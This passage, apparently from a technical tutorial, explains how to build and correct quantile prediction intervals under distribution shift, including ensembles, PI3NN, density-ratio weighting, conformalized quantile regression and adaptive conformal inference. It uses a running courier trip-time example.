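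Part of the gain comes from fitting quantiles to residuals rather than from combining the two widths. In the main experiment, which mostly used tree-based models, the intervals from ordinary quantile regression were 28% wider than the combined ones, but only 3% wider when it also fitted its quantiles to residuals. Fitting residuals is therefore worth trying even without an ensemble.

The method adds widths, but the variances of independent errors add, so the interval is too wide if both scale factors are 1. In the running example, the half-width would then be 2.56 + 3.84 = 6.41 minutes (the two terms are rounded), which covers 92% of trips. The fitted factors correct this on average over the held-out source data, but the correction may be wrong for inputs where disagreement is much larger than in that data.

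### Orthonormal certificates

Orthonormal certificates, which Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz use to flag unfamiliar inputs, need only one trained network. Let φ(x) be the vector of outputs from its last hidden layer, and let each column of a matrix C be one certificate. In a simple version, training chooses C to minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big\|C^\top \varphi(x_i)\big\|^2 + \lambda\,\big\|C^\top C - I\big\|^2$$

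The first term pushes every certificate's output towards zero on the training data. The second keeps the certificates at length one and at right angles to each other, so they can't all become zero or be identical. For a new input x, the score is ‖Cᵀφ(x)‖², and a high score marks the input as unfamiliar.

Suppose the features are a trip's route length and its straight-line distance, which are nearly equal in the source data. The best single certificate is their difference divided by √2. A trip with a 12-kilometre route around a river and a straight-line distance of 5 kilometres gets a score of 24.5. But a 12-kilometre trip along a straight road gets zero, even though the firm has never delivered further than 5 kilometres. Linear certificates detect inputs that break a pattern in the features, but can miss inputs that follow the pattern outside the range of the source data.

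Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz tested the certificates on image classification and measured how well the scores separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones. They left combining the score with a prediction interval to future work. The firm could add a multiple of the score to the interval's half-width, but it can't estimate that multiple from the source data, because the score is close to zero on all of them.

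### PI3NN: starting with wide intervals

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *PI3NN*, build intervals from three networks, all of which they train with squared error instead of the pinball loss:

1. Train the first network to predict the mean, and add a constant so that half of the training outcomes lie above the prediction.
2. Train the second network on the outcomes above this line to predict their distance from it.
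3. Train the third network in the same way on the outcomes below.
4. Multiply each predicted distance by a constant, chosen so that the intended share of training outcomes falls outside each bound.

In the running example, outcomes above the median are on average 1.60 minutes away from it. Multiplying by 1.61 gives the usual 2.56 minutes. Changing the nominal level requires new multipliers but no retraining. Because the multipliers come from the training data, overfitting can still make the intervals too narrow. Choosing the multipliers on held-out data would be safer.

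Liu and colleagues train the two distance networks twice to widen the intervals on unfamiliar inputs. After the first round, they calculate each network's average output and set its output bias to ten times that average for the start of the second round. The distance for the firm's trips would start near 16 minutes, and training would lower it to 1.60 where there are data. Away from the data, the loss does not penalize a large distance, but the distance can still fall because the network shares its parameters across all inputs. If training lowered only the output bias, the distance would fall equally everywhere and the method would have no effect.

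Liu and colleagues tested this on a function of ten inputs, the sum of their cubes divided by ten, with 5,000 training points. Every input had a mean of 0 in the training data and 2 in the test data. They gave each point a confidence score, the average interval width in training divided by the width at that point, capped at 1. With the high start, the average score was 0.91 on the training data and 0.28 on the test data, so the test intervals were roughly three to four times as wide. With the normal start, the scores were 0.92 and 0.80.

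They also trained the networks to predict arrival delays using 18,000 flights from the smallest American airports, then applied them to larger airports, where flights and taxi times are longer. The table shows the average confidence scores.

| Test airports | PI3NN, high start | PI3NN, normal start | Simultaneous quantile regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large hubs | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Medium hubs | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
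| Small hubs | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Smallest airports, as in training | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The quantile network's intervals hardly changed, while those of PI3NN widened with the size of the airport. But these scores measure width rather than coverage, so intervals that are far too wide score as well as intervals that widen by the right amount. In the test with ten inputs, outcomes average 0 in training and 14 after the shift. A 90% interval 3.6 times the correct width for the training data extends only about 6 above and below the prediction, so it could still miss most outcomes if the network extrapolates badly.

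Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the networks have enough linear pieces outside the data, which training does not guarantee. A quantile network that outputs a median and positive distances from it could also use the high start, although Liu and colleagues did not test this.

### Weighting the loss towards a known target

If the firm already knows which trips it will face, it can try to reduce the error on them. Under covariate shift, it can weight each training point by the density ratio r(x), which says how much more common an input is in the target data than in the source data. The training loss becomes

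$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n r(x_i)\,\rho_\tau\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)$$

The expected value of the weighted pinball loss under the source distribution equals the expected value of the ordinary pinball loss under the target distribution. In the earlier example, trips longer than 4 kilometres made up 5% of trips in the source data and 60% in the second city. Each long trip therefore gets a weight of 0.60/0.05 = 12, and each shorter trip gets a weight of 0.40/0.95 ≈ 0.42.

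With many inputs, the firm has to estimate the ratio, for which it needs inputs from the second city but no trip times. Feng, He and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Nonparametric Quantile Regression under Covariate Shift*, train a separate network u(x) to minimise

$$\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i=1}^m u\big(x_i^{\text{source}}\big)^2 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m u\big(x_i^{\text{target}}\big)$$

For long trips, the expected value is 0.05u²/2 − 0.60u, which is smallest at the correct weight, u = 12. Feng and colleagues cap the ratio when it can become very large, because otherwise a few training points could dominate the loss.

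They tested the method on simulated data with three inputs and heavy-tailed noise. The mean of one input fell from 0.63 to 0.43 in the mild shift and from 0.80 to 0.33 in the strong one. In the strong shift, the density ratio has no upper limit. The table shows the mean squared error of the estimated quantiles on target inputs, with 2,048 training points.

| Quantile level | Mild shift, no weights | Mild shift, estimated weights | Strong shift, no weights | Strong shift, estimated weights |
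|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.059 | 0.063 | 0.124 | 0.099 |
| 50% | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.122 | 0.055 |
| 95% | 0.059 | 0.060 | 0.243 | 0.142 |

Weighting made almost no difference under the mild shift, where a flexible network can fit the source and target inputs equally well. Under the strong shift it reduced the error at the 95% level by 42%, but by only 6% with 512 training points. Feng and colleagues also prove that ordinary training achieves the best possible rate of convergence if the ratio is bounded. If the ratio is unbounded but has a finite second moment, their bound for training with the true, capped ratio shrinks faster than the bound for ordinary training only when the number of inputs is more than twice the smoothness s. *Adaptive deep nonparametric regression from dependent data under covariate shift* (Kengne and Ockegna, 2026) extends the two-step method to dependent observations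 and proves error bounds for it.

Weighting adds no information about long trips. If the firm has 1,000 source trips, only 50 of them are long, and a 90% quantile estimated from those 50 has a standard error of about half a minute, whatever their weight. The weighted data are about as informative as 136 unweighted trips from the second city. Weighting also can't help with 12-kilometre trips if the source data contain none, because the ratio requires dividing by zero. Under a conditional shift, it gives more weight to the wrong outcomes.

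### Fine-tuning on a few target examples

If the firm has some trip times from the second city, it can fine-tune the network, which means continuing to train it on those trips. The fewer the trips, the fewer parameters it should change. The smallest useful change is to adjust only the two output biases, which moves each bound by an amount that is the same for every trip. With 30 trips, the upper bound then has a standard error of 0.62 minutes. That is accurate enough to correct a shift of 2 minutes, but if the cities differed by only a few seconds, the adjustment would add more error than it removed.

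If the firm believes that only the average has changed, it can shift both bounds by the mean error of the old interval's centre. With 30 trips, this shift has a standard error of 0.37 minutes, but it can't correct the interval's width.

Changing more parameters lets the correction depend on the input but makes overfitting more likely. According to the formula for linear models, fully refitting an output layer with 20 inputs to 100 trips would reduce the coverage of an 80% interval to about 64%. A low learning rate, early stopping or a penalty on the distance from the old parameters limits overfitting by keeping the network close to what it learned in the first city. The firm should keep some of the new trips out of fine-tuning to measure coverage.

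Training on the source data first doesn't always help. Qiao et al. (2024), in *Transfer Learning for High-Dimensional Quantile Regression with Statistical Guarantee*, prove for linear models that source data improve the error bound if source and target are similar enough, and propose an algorithm to select useful sources. The firm can compare its fine-tuned network with a simple model trained only on the new trips, using the interval score on trips that weren't used to train either.

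### Training across several environments

When the firm has data from a few cities but none from the next one, the weight each city gets in the loss affects the intervals. Suppose trips average 10 minutes in one city and 16 in another, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes in both, and the network doesn't know which city a trip belongs to. If 90% of the training trips come from the first city, minimising the ordinary pinball loss gives the interval [7.56, 14.13], which covers 87% of trips in the first city and 17% in the second. Giving both cities equal total weight gives [8.32, 17.68], which covers 80% in each.

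The firm can go further and minimise the loss in whichever city has the highest loss. This helps cities that the network predicts badly, but a city with noisy trip times has a high loss even when its quantiles are perfect, so it could dominate training. The firm can best choose settings such as the number of training passes by testing the network on a city left out of training, since a random sample of trips from all cities would not show how the network performs in a new one.

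### The rate of widening is an assumption

Suppose two cities have identical trip times up to 5 kilometres but very different ones beyond that. Source data with only short trips look the same in both, so no training method can use them to determine which city they came from, or how wide the interval at 12 kilometres should be. Every method that widens the interval therefore relies on an assumption. In an ensemble, the assumption comes from the networks' design and random starting parameters, and in PI3NN, it comes from the choice to multiply the initial bias by ten.

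In *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, Pfister and Bühlmann (2024) explicitly assume that the slope of a conditional quantile outside the observed range stays between its smallest and largest values inside that range. They use this to derive upper and lower limits on the quantile. Suppose the firm's 10% and 90% quantiles are 7.44 and 12.56 minutes at 5 kilometres, and both rise by between 1.2 and 1.8 minutes per kilometre within the data. At 12 kilometres, the 10% quantile is then at least 7.44 + 7 × 1.2 = 15.84 minutes, and the 90% quantile is at most 12.56 + 7 × 1.8 = 25.16 minutes. The next table compares this interval with the straight-line interval from the earlier example.

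| At 12 kilometres | Coverage of [17.94, 23.06] | Coverage of [15.84, 25.16] |
|---|---|---|
| The mean rises by 1.5 minutes per kilometre, with a standard deviation of 2 | 80% | 98% |
| The mean rises by 1.8 minutes per kilometre | 58% | 90% |
| The standard deviation grows to 4.8 minutes | 41% | 67% |
| A river adds 5 minutes | 11% | 43% |

The wider interval covers at least 80% of trips in the first two cases, where the assumption holds, but not in the other two, where the assumption is false. A dispatcher who knows the roads can judge whether long trips are likely to take more than 1.8 minutes per extra kilometre, but it is much harder to judge whether ten is the right multiplier for a network's initial bias.

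## Correcting the intervals with labelled examples from the new dataset

Once the courier firm has timed some trips in the second city, it can measure how wrong its intervals are there instead of having to assume it. The simplest correction extends every interval by the same number of minutes at each end. Conformal prediction chooses that number to guarantee coverage on average over the city's trips.

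### Conformalized quantile regression

Romano and colleagues combined conformal prediction with quantile networks and called the result conformalized quantile regression. The firm needs a trained network with bounds l(x) and u(x), and n trips from the second city that it has timed but not used for training or fine-tuning. It then takes four steps:

1. Calculate the network's interval for each of the n trips.
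2. Give each trip the score

$$E_i = \max\big(l(x_i) - y_i,\ y_i - u(x_i)\big)$$

3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and let c be the score at position k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For every new trip, use the interval [l(x) − c, u(x) + c].

The score is the distance from the trip time to the nearer bound, with a minus sign if the trip time lies inside the interval. The correction c can therefore be negative too, which makes the intervals narrower. For example, suppose trip times in the second city still average 10 minutes but have a standard deviation of only 1 minute. With many labelled trips, c is about −1.28, which turns [7.44, 12.56] into [8.72, 11.28].

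Here is a small example with nine trips, for all of which the network gives [7.44, 12.56].

| Trip time | 10.2 | 10.9 | 9.0 | 11.5 | 12.0 | 12.6 | 13.1 | 13.9 | 15.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −2.36 | −1.66 | −1.56 | −1.06 | −0.56 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 1.34 | 2.64 |

For an 80% interval, k is 0.8 × 10 = 8. The eighth score is 1.34, so the corrected interval is [6.10, 13.90].

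### Why this guarantees coverage

A new trip time y lies inside the corrected interval exactly when its score is at most c, because y ≥ l(x) − c and y ≤ u(x) + c together mean that neither term of the score exceeds c. Coverage therefore depends on where the new trip's score ranks among the others.

If the nine timed trips and the next one are exchangeable and no scores tie, the new trip's score is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks. It is at most the eighth-lowest of the other nine scores exactly when it is among the lowest eight of all ten, which has probability 8/10. In general the probability is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1). If many scores are equal, coverage can be higher. Romano and colleagues saw this on two datasets of Facebook comments, where their corrected forests covered too many outcomes.

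The proof treats the network as fixed, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how accurate the network is or which data the firm trained it on. The firm can therefore use the network from the first city. But the timed trips must be exchangeable with the trips the firm will use the intervals for. A correction calculated from trips in the first city has no guarantee in the second, which is why conformalized quantile regression, at a nominal level of 95%, covered only 56% of outcomes under hard shift in the engineering benchmark. Under covariate shift, a reweighted version of the method can use labels from the source data.

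### Results without a shift

Romano and colleagues tested the method on 11 datasets with a target coverage of 90%. They split each dataset at random 20 times, so the calibration and test data came from the same source. They divided each dataset's outcomes by their average absolute value to make interval lengths comparable between datasets.

| Method | Coverage | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile network | 88.5% | 1.49 |
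| Quantile network, corrected | 90.1% | 1.40 |
| Quantile forest | 92.6% | 2.23 |
| Quantile forest, corrected | 90.3% | 1.41 |
| Ordinary network, conformal interval of constant width | 89.9% | 2.16 |
| Ordinary network, conformal interval scaled by predicted error | 90.0% | 1.81 |

The corrected network had higher coverage and shorter intervals than the raw one, even though half of its training data went to calibration. Romano and colleagues suggest this is because the correction narrows intervals that are too wide and widens those that are too narrow, and because it let them tune the network's quantile levels for short intervals.

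All the conformal methods had the right coverage, but the constant-width intervals from the ordinary networks were 54% longer than those of the corrected quantile network. Conformal prediction gives the right average coverage, while the length of the intervals depends on how well the network's bounds match the amount of noise at each input.

### When the outcomes have moved to one side

When the mean trip time in the second city is 12 minutes and the standard deviation is still 2, the old interval [7.44, 12.56] covers 60% of trips, as shown earlier. With many labelled trips, conformalized quantile regression extends the interval by about 1.14 minutes at each end, to [6.30, 13.70]. This restores coverage to 80%, but the interval is 7.4 minutes wide, where 5.1 would be enough, and nearly all the trips outside it are longer than 13.70 minutes. Extending the lower end adds almost no coverage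 because hardly any trips take between 6.30 and 7.44 minutes.

Alternatively, the firm can correct each end separately. It ranks the values l(x) − y to correct the lower bound and the values y − u(x) to correct the upper bound, using α/2 for each. Here the lower correction is −2 and the upper correction is +2, so the interval moves up by two minutes and its width stays the same.

| Correction | Interval | Width | Trips below | Trips above | Expected interval score |
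|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | [7.44, 12.56] | 5.1 | 1% | 39% | 10.68 |
| Same amount at both ends | [6.30, 13.70] | 7.4 | 0.2% | 20% | 9.61 |
| Each end separately | [9.44, 14.56] | 5.1 | 10% | 10% | 7.02 |

The common correction fixes coverage but closes only about 30% of the gap in interval score between the old interval and the ideal one.

Separate corrections guarantee the miss rate at each end, which is a stronger requirement, but they can make the intervals longer. In the experiments by Romano and colleagues, they increased the average length of the corrected network's intervals from 1.40 to 1.58 at about the same coverage. They make most sense when the misses are clearly on one side, or when late trips are worse than early ones. The firm should choose between the two methods before it calculates the final correction, or use other trips to make the choice. If it tries both on the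 same labels and keeps the shorter intervals, the guarantee no longer strictly holds.

A third option is to shift both bounds by the average error of the interval's centre, as in fine-tuning, and then apply an ordinary conformal correction. With 40 timed trips, the firm can use 20 for each step. Allowing for the error in the estimated shift makes the ideal interval only about 0.1 minutes wider.

### How many labels it takes

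If k is larger than n, there is no score at position k, and the only interval with a guarantee is infinitely wide. To avoid this, n must be at least (1 − α)/α. An 80% interval requires at least four labels, a 90% interval nine, a 95% interval 19 and a 99% interval 99. Correcting each end of an 80% interval separately requires at least nine labels, because each bound then has a nominal level of 90%.

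These are minimum numbers, and intervals based on so few labels are unreliable. The guarantee averages over all the calibration sets that the firm could have drawn, but the firm has only one. If its trips are independent and the scores have no ties, the coverage that results from a particular set of labels follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. For a 90% interval this gives:

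| Labels | Score used | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance that coverage is below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Highest | 9.0 points | 23% |
| 49 | 45th lowest | 4.2 points | 12% |
| 99 | 90th lowest | 3.0 points | 6% |
| 999 | 900th lowest | 0.9 points | Almost 0% |

About 100 labels are therefore enough to correct a large failure, such as coverage of 60%, but not to distinguish coverage of 88% from 90%. Labels collected under similar conditions provide less information. If the firm times all 99 trips on one rainy day, it learns little about how the weather affects trips during the rest of the year.

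Labels used for training can't also be used for calibration, which gives pretrained forecasters an advantage on short series. *Foundation models for time series forecasting* (Achour, Bouher and colleagues, 2025) compared such forecasters with statistical models and boosted trees, using constant-width conformal intervals for all of them. The statistical models used 80% of each series for training and 20% for calibration, whereas the pretrained models needed only some of it as context and could use the rest for calibration. Achour and colleagues found that the pretrained models' intervals were more reliable when data were scarce, partly because their point forecasts were more accurate and partly because the larger calibration sets made the correction more stable.

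### Right on average, wrong for some trips

The guarantee is only marginal, meaning that it applies to coverage averaged over all trips. Suppose quiet trips in the second city are the same as before, with a mean of 10 minutes and a standard deviation of 1, but rush-hour trips now average 13 minutes with a standard deviation of 3. Half of the trips are in the rush hour. The network's old intervals cover 80% of quiet trips and 60% of rush-hour trips, so total coverage is 70%. Conformalized quantile regression adds 0.53 minutes at each end of every interval. This raises total coverage to 80%, but coverage is now 93% for quiet trips, whose intervals were already right, and only 67% for rush-hour trips.

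The direct solution is to calculate a separate correction for each group, which is called Mondrian conformal prediction. The guarantee then holds within each group, as long as the firm defines the groups in advance. However, every group needs its own labels. If 99 labels are split evenly among ten groups, each group has about ten, which is barely enough for a 90% interval.

*Local Conformal Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates* (Dubey, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to let the correction vary smoothly instead. The paper's networks approximate scattering amplitudes, which physicists use to calculate how likely a particle collision is to have a given result. A network takes microseconds to approximate an amplitude that can take minutes or hours to calculate exactly. One of the networks outputs 49 quantiles of the amplitude for collisions that produce a Z boson and a gluon. Most of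 the collisions in the data have a low invariant mass (the combined energy of the two particles, measured in the frame where their momenta cancel), and the network is least accurate for the few with a high one.

With a nominal level of 68%, the raw quantile network had about the right coverage at low masses but too little above roughly 400 GeV. Conformalized quantile regression corrected the global coverage but not the coverage in the high-mass tail, because most of the calibration points that determine the correction c have low masses. In a harder version with a second gluon, the raw network's coverage fell below 20% at high masses. The global correction then narrowed the intervals everywhere, including in the tail, where they were already too narrow.

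The new method, called FALCON, adds a local correction before the global one:

1. Choose ten regions along the mass axis and calculate 100 exact amplitudes in each.
2. Find the conformal correction for each region separately.
3. Connect the ten corrections with straight lines to get a correction r(x) for every mass.
4. Subtract r(x) from the scores of 5,000 other labelled points, and find the global correction c from the results.
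5. Use the interval [l(x) − r(x) − c, u(x) + r(x) + c].

The fourth step is needed because interpolation alone doesn't guarantee coverage. Since r(x) doesn't depend on the 5,000 points, the new scores are still exchangeable, and the usual proof applies. Dubey and colleagues found coverage close to 68% across the mass range, except where there were too few test points to measure it reliably. With two gluons, coverage was mostly less than ten percentage points above the nominal level.

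Correcting by region still doesn't guarantee local coverage, so the result depends on choosing useful regions. When Dubey and colleagues placed the regions by both mass and scattering angle, coverage got worse. The network already handled the angle well, and the additional corrections mostly added noise. Coverage also dropped above 1,100 GeV, where they had placed no region. Ten labelled points per region were enough for the marginal guarantee, but local coverage became stable only with about 100. With the global correction, coverage fluctuated strongly with 50 points and came close to the nominal level with 500.

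The firm can't get 100 trips in each of ten distance bands as easily as physicists can calculate any number of amplitudes at any mass. It would do better with two or three groups whose errors it expects to differ, such as quiet and rush-hour trips.

### Relabelling the quantile levels

The firm can also use the labels to adjust the quantile level it asks for, as described earlier for held-out source data. A relabelling map g adjusts every level, so the corrected quantile at level τ is the network's quantile at level g(τ).

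Isotonic recalibration estimates the map by calculating, for each level t, the share of labelled outcomes below the network's t-quantile. It then fits a curve to these shares that never decreases as t rises. To get the 90% quantile, the firm finds the level at which the curve reaches 90% and uses the network's quantile at that level.

Relabelling works better than conformalized quantile regression when the noise grows by the same factor everywhere. Suppose the standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.5 minutes in quiet hours and from 3 to 4.5 in the rush hour, with the means unchanged. Using the network's 2.7% and 97.3% quantiles as the ends of the interval then gives 80% coverage for both kinds of trip. Conformalized quantile regression instead adds 1.04 minutes to each end of every interval, so the intervals cover 88% of quiet-hour trips and 72% of rush-hour trips.

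Relabelling works less well when the outcomes have shifted. If the mean rises from 10 to 12 minutes, the correct 10% quantile is the network's 39% quantile, and the correct 90% quantile is its 98.9% quantile. A network with a grid from 0.1 to 0.9 doesn't output the 98.9% quantile, and other networks estimate such extreme quantiles poorly. If the mean rises to 15, the firm would need the 99.99% quantile for the upper bound. Adding minutes to the bounds doesn't require these extreme quantiles.

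### What recalibration did for pretrained forecasters

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* applied isotonic recalibration to its 14 pretrained forecasters, fitting one map for each model and dataset on the earliest 20% of the forecasts and testing it on the later ones. This was possible for 42 of the dataset configurations. The table shows how much the three calibration errors changed.

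| Model | Pooled error | Per-horizon error | Quantile-conditioned error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-T5-Base | −62% | −39% | −32% |
| Sundial | −58% | −39% | −34% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | −51% | −29% | −26% |
| Chronos-2 | −40% | −17% | −15% |
| TiRex | −16% | −5% | −6% |
| Moirai-Large | −12% | −1% | −2% |
| All 14 models together | −37% | −19% | −15% |

The models with the largest pooled errors gained most from recalibration. Chronos-2's 90% intervals for daily traffic speeds in Seattle covered only 77% of the later outcomes, and recalibration raised this to 91%. Models that were already fairly well calibrated gained little, and the per-horizon error fell for only 62% of all model-dataset pairs. A firm should therefore test the recalibrated intervals on later data before adopting them.

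The improvement was smaller partly because the data changed over time. When the November study drew the calibration forecasts at random instead of taking the earliest ones, the pooled error fell by 67%. Random draws make the calibration and test data nearly exchangeable, but a deployed forecaster can't be calibrated on future data, so 37% is the more realistic figure.

### Why one map cannot fix every error

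The pooled error improves most because it is the only one of the three that a single map can always remove, given enough data. In the earlier example, the firm's predicted 90% quantiles cover 92% of trips one hour ahead and 88% one day ahead, so the pooled error is already zero. Asking for a higher level would improve coverage one day ahead but also raise coverage one hour ahead, where it is already too high. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* proves that no single map can reduce the per-horizon error below half of the original difference between the per-horizon and pooled errors.

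The same applies to errors that depend on the predicted value. In that example, the low predictions cover 83% of trips and the high ones 97%, and any change of level moves both in the same direction. In some cases constructed for the study, every recalibration map that removes the pooled error raises the quantile-conditioned error by almost 50 points. Real data were less extreme, but when Moirai-Small predicted high air pollution, 27% of outcomes were below its 10% quantile. Recalibration reduced the part of the error that depends on the predicted value only from 4.1 to 3.8 points.

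Fixing these errors requires more than one map, such as one for each horizon or one each for low and high predictions. Each map then has fewer labels, so this is worthwhile only with a long history. If the firm needs forecasts for only one horizon, for example to plan the next day's shifts, it can fit a single map to that horizon.

### When labels arrive over time

A courier firm learns each trip time soon after making the prediction, so it can keep adjusting its intervals. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a simple rule for this. It replaces the fixed miss rate α in the conformal correction with a working level α_t, which it updates after every outcome:

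$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)$$

Here err_t is 1 if the last interval missed the outcome and 0 if it covered it, and γ is a step size. The next interval uses the (1 − α_{t+1}) quantile of past scores. For 80% intervals and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working level by 0.004, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.001. These changes cancel out when the intervals miss one trip in five.

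The rule guarantees long-run coverage without any assumption about the data. Over T outcomes, the share of misses differs from α by at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\, 1 - \alpha_1) + \gamma}{\gamma\, T}$$

The proof has two steps. First, the working level can't go far below 0 or above 1. Below 0 the interval is infinite, so the next outcome can't be a miss and the level rises. Above 1 the interval is empty, so the next outcome must be a miss and the level falls. Second, the total change in the level equals γ times the sum of the terms α − err_t. Since the first step limits the total change, the average of those terms must shrink as T grows.

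With γ = 0.005 and a starting level of 0.2, the bound is 16 percentage points after 1,000 trips and 1.6 points after 10,000, so the guarantee is weak for short periods. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) points out that the guarantee applies only to the realised share of misses over time, not to the probability that the next interval covers its outcome. A method that alternates between very wide and very narrow intervals could satisfy it.

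To see how quickly the rule adapts, suppose the mean trip time rises overnight from 10 to 12 minutes and the firm keeps its old list of scores. The firm now needs a correction of 1.14 minutes, which only 6.4% of the old scores exceed, so the working level has to fall from 0.20 to 0.064. With a step size of γ = 0.005, this takes about 27 more misses than correct intervals would have produced. After 150 trips, the miss rate is still about 27%. With γ = 0.05, it takes fewer than three extra misses, but six misses in a row are enough to make the next interval infinite. Replacing old scores with recent ones also speeds up the adjustment. Later methods, which *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026) uses as benchmarks, combine several step sizes instead of choosing one.

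Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, with 90% intervals around forecasts from a GARCH model. They measured coverage over moving windows of 500 trading days. With a fixed level, coverage moved far from 90% for some stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive level, coverage stayed about as close to 90% as it would if each day independently had a 10% chance of a miss.

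Coverage over shorter periods can be much worse. In *Local Matters*, Sanchela and Anand (2026) describe a quantile network for wind power whose intervals covered 90.2% of 1,000 outcomes but only 54.7% in some 24-hour windows they selected. They also show that under the adaptive rule, the shortfall in coverage over any w consecutive outcomes is exactly the fall in the working level divided by γw. If the level falls by 0.1 over 100 trips at γ = 0.005, coverage in that period is 20 percentage points too low. Their variant of the rule gives more weight to misses when recent coverage is poor, and they report better local coverage on nine energy datasets.

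### A test on pretrained forecasters

Cho and Matteson (2026), in *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, applied adaptive conformal inference to Chronos, Moirai and TimesFM on four daily series. They used 80% intervals, forecasts up to 16 days ahead and a step size of 0.005. They measured total coverage and how far coverage over 100 consecutive forecasts typically was from 80%. This local error would be about 4 percentage points if the intervals were correct and the outcomes were independent. The table shows the results for Chronos one to four days ahead.

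| Series | Coverage, original | Coverage, adaptive | Local error, original | Local error, adaptive | Local error, GARCH correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 79.6% | 80.3% | 7.9 | 10.0 | 5.1 |
| Colorado River flow | 82.2% | 80.4% | 8.9 | 19.2 | 6.2 |
| Electricity demand | 76.2% | 79.5% | 8.0 | 15.4 | 5.7 |
| Nitrogen dioxide | 79.8% | 79.5% | 8.0 | 15.7 | 6.4 |

The adaptive rule kept total coverage close to the nominal level, as guaranteed. Its coverage was between about 77% and 81% across all models and horizons, whereas that of the original intervals was as low as 66%. But its local error was larger than that of the original intervals in all 36 combinations of series, model and range of horizons, and other step sizes did not fix this. The rule therefore helps when the original intervals have the wrong coverage overall, but it can make intervals less reliable from month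 to month when their average coverage is already close to the nominal level.

The rule reacts only to whether an interval missed, so a miss by one minute has the same effect as a miss by an hour. Cho and Matteson's GARCH correction, in the last column, uses the size of the errors. It divides each past error by the spread the forecaster predicted, fits a GARCH model to these ratios, and multiplies the next interval's width by the spread the model predicts for the next ratio. One large error is enough to widen the next interval considerably. The correction had the smallest local error in nearly every comparison, but it relies on a model of how volatility changes and has no distribution-free guarantee. Its advantage was smaller for 95% intervals at long horizons, where adaptive conformal inference was competitive on the river data.

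## Correcting the intervals without labels from the new dataset

Before the courier firm opens in a second city, it has no trip times from there to correct its intervals with. It may already have a list of orders from future customers, with distances and hours, or timed trips from many other cities. The firm can use either in place of the missing labels, but only under an assumption that it can't check until the first trip times come in.

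### Weighting the old scores

If the only difference between the cities is the mix of trips, the source data still show how long each kind of trip takes. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, adapted conformal prediction to this case by weighting the scores with the same density ratio r(x) as in the weighted training loss. For quantile networks, their method works as follows:

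1. Calculate the scores of n timed source trips that the firm did not use for training, as in conformalized quantile regression.
2. For a new trip with input x, give each source trip the share

$$p_i = \frac{r(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^n r(x_j) + r(x)}$$

3. Give the remaining share, r(x) divided by the same sum, to a score of infinity, which stands in for the new trip's unknown score.
4. Let c be the lowest score at which the shares of that score and all lower ones add up to at least 1 − α, and use the interval [l(x) − c, u(x) + c].

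If all the ratios are equal, this is the ordinary method.

The method works because the shares above are the trips' probabilities of being the new one when the new trip is shuffled in with the n source trips. Without a shift, each of the n + 1 trips is equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, a kind of trip that is 12 times as common in the second city is 12 times as likely to be the new one. The new trip's score is therefore at or below the weighted quantile with probability at least 1 − α. Using infinity in place of the unknown score can only widen the interval.

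Suppose the firm has five source trips, and longer trips are more common in the second city. The table lists the five trips from lowest to highest score.

| Distance | 3 km | 1 km | 4 km | 5 km | 2 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −1.9 | −0.8 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Density ratio | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Running total | 1.0 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 6.0 |

The ordinary method would use the highest score, 1.4, for every 80% interval. With weights, the correction depends on the new trip:

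| New trip | Its density ratio | Running total needed | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 0.4 | 0.8 × 6.4 = 5.12 | 0.5 |
| 3 km | 1.0 | 0.8 × 7.0 = 5.60 | 1.4 |
| 5 km | 2.4 | 0.8 × 8.4 = 6.72 | Infinite |

For the 5-kilometre trip, the five source trips have only 71% of the weight, so the cumulative weight doesn't reach 80% at any finite score, and the interval is infinite. In general, this happens when the new trip's share of the weight exceeds α. An 80% interval is finite only if the new trip's ratio is at most a quarter of the source trips' total, and a 95% interval only if it is at most a nineteenth.

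### Estimating the density ratio with a classifier

Tibshirani and colleagues estimate the ratio by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If it gives an input the probability p(x) of coming from the target data, the estimated ratio is

$$\hat r(x) = \frac{p(x)}{1 - p(x)}$$

In the earlier example, trips longer than 4 kilometres make up 5% of source trips and 60% of trips in the second city. With equal numbers of trips from both cities, the probability that a long trip comes from the second city is 0.60/0.65 = 92%. The odds are 12 to 1, which is the correct ratio (60% to 5%). Doubling the number of source trips would halve all the odds, but the shares would stay the same because the constant factor cancels.

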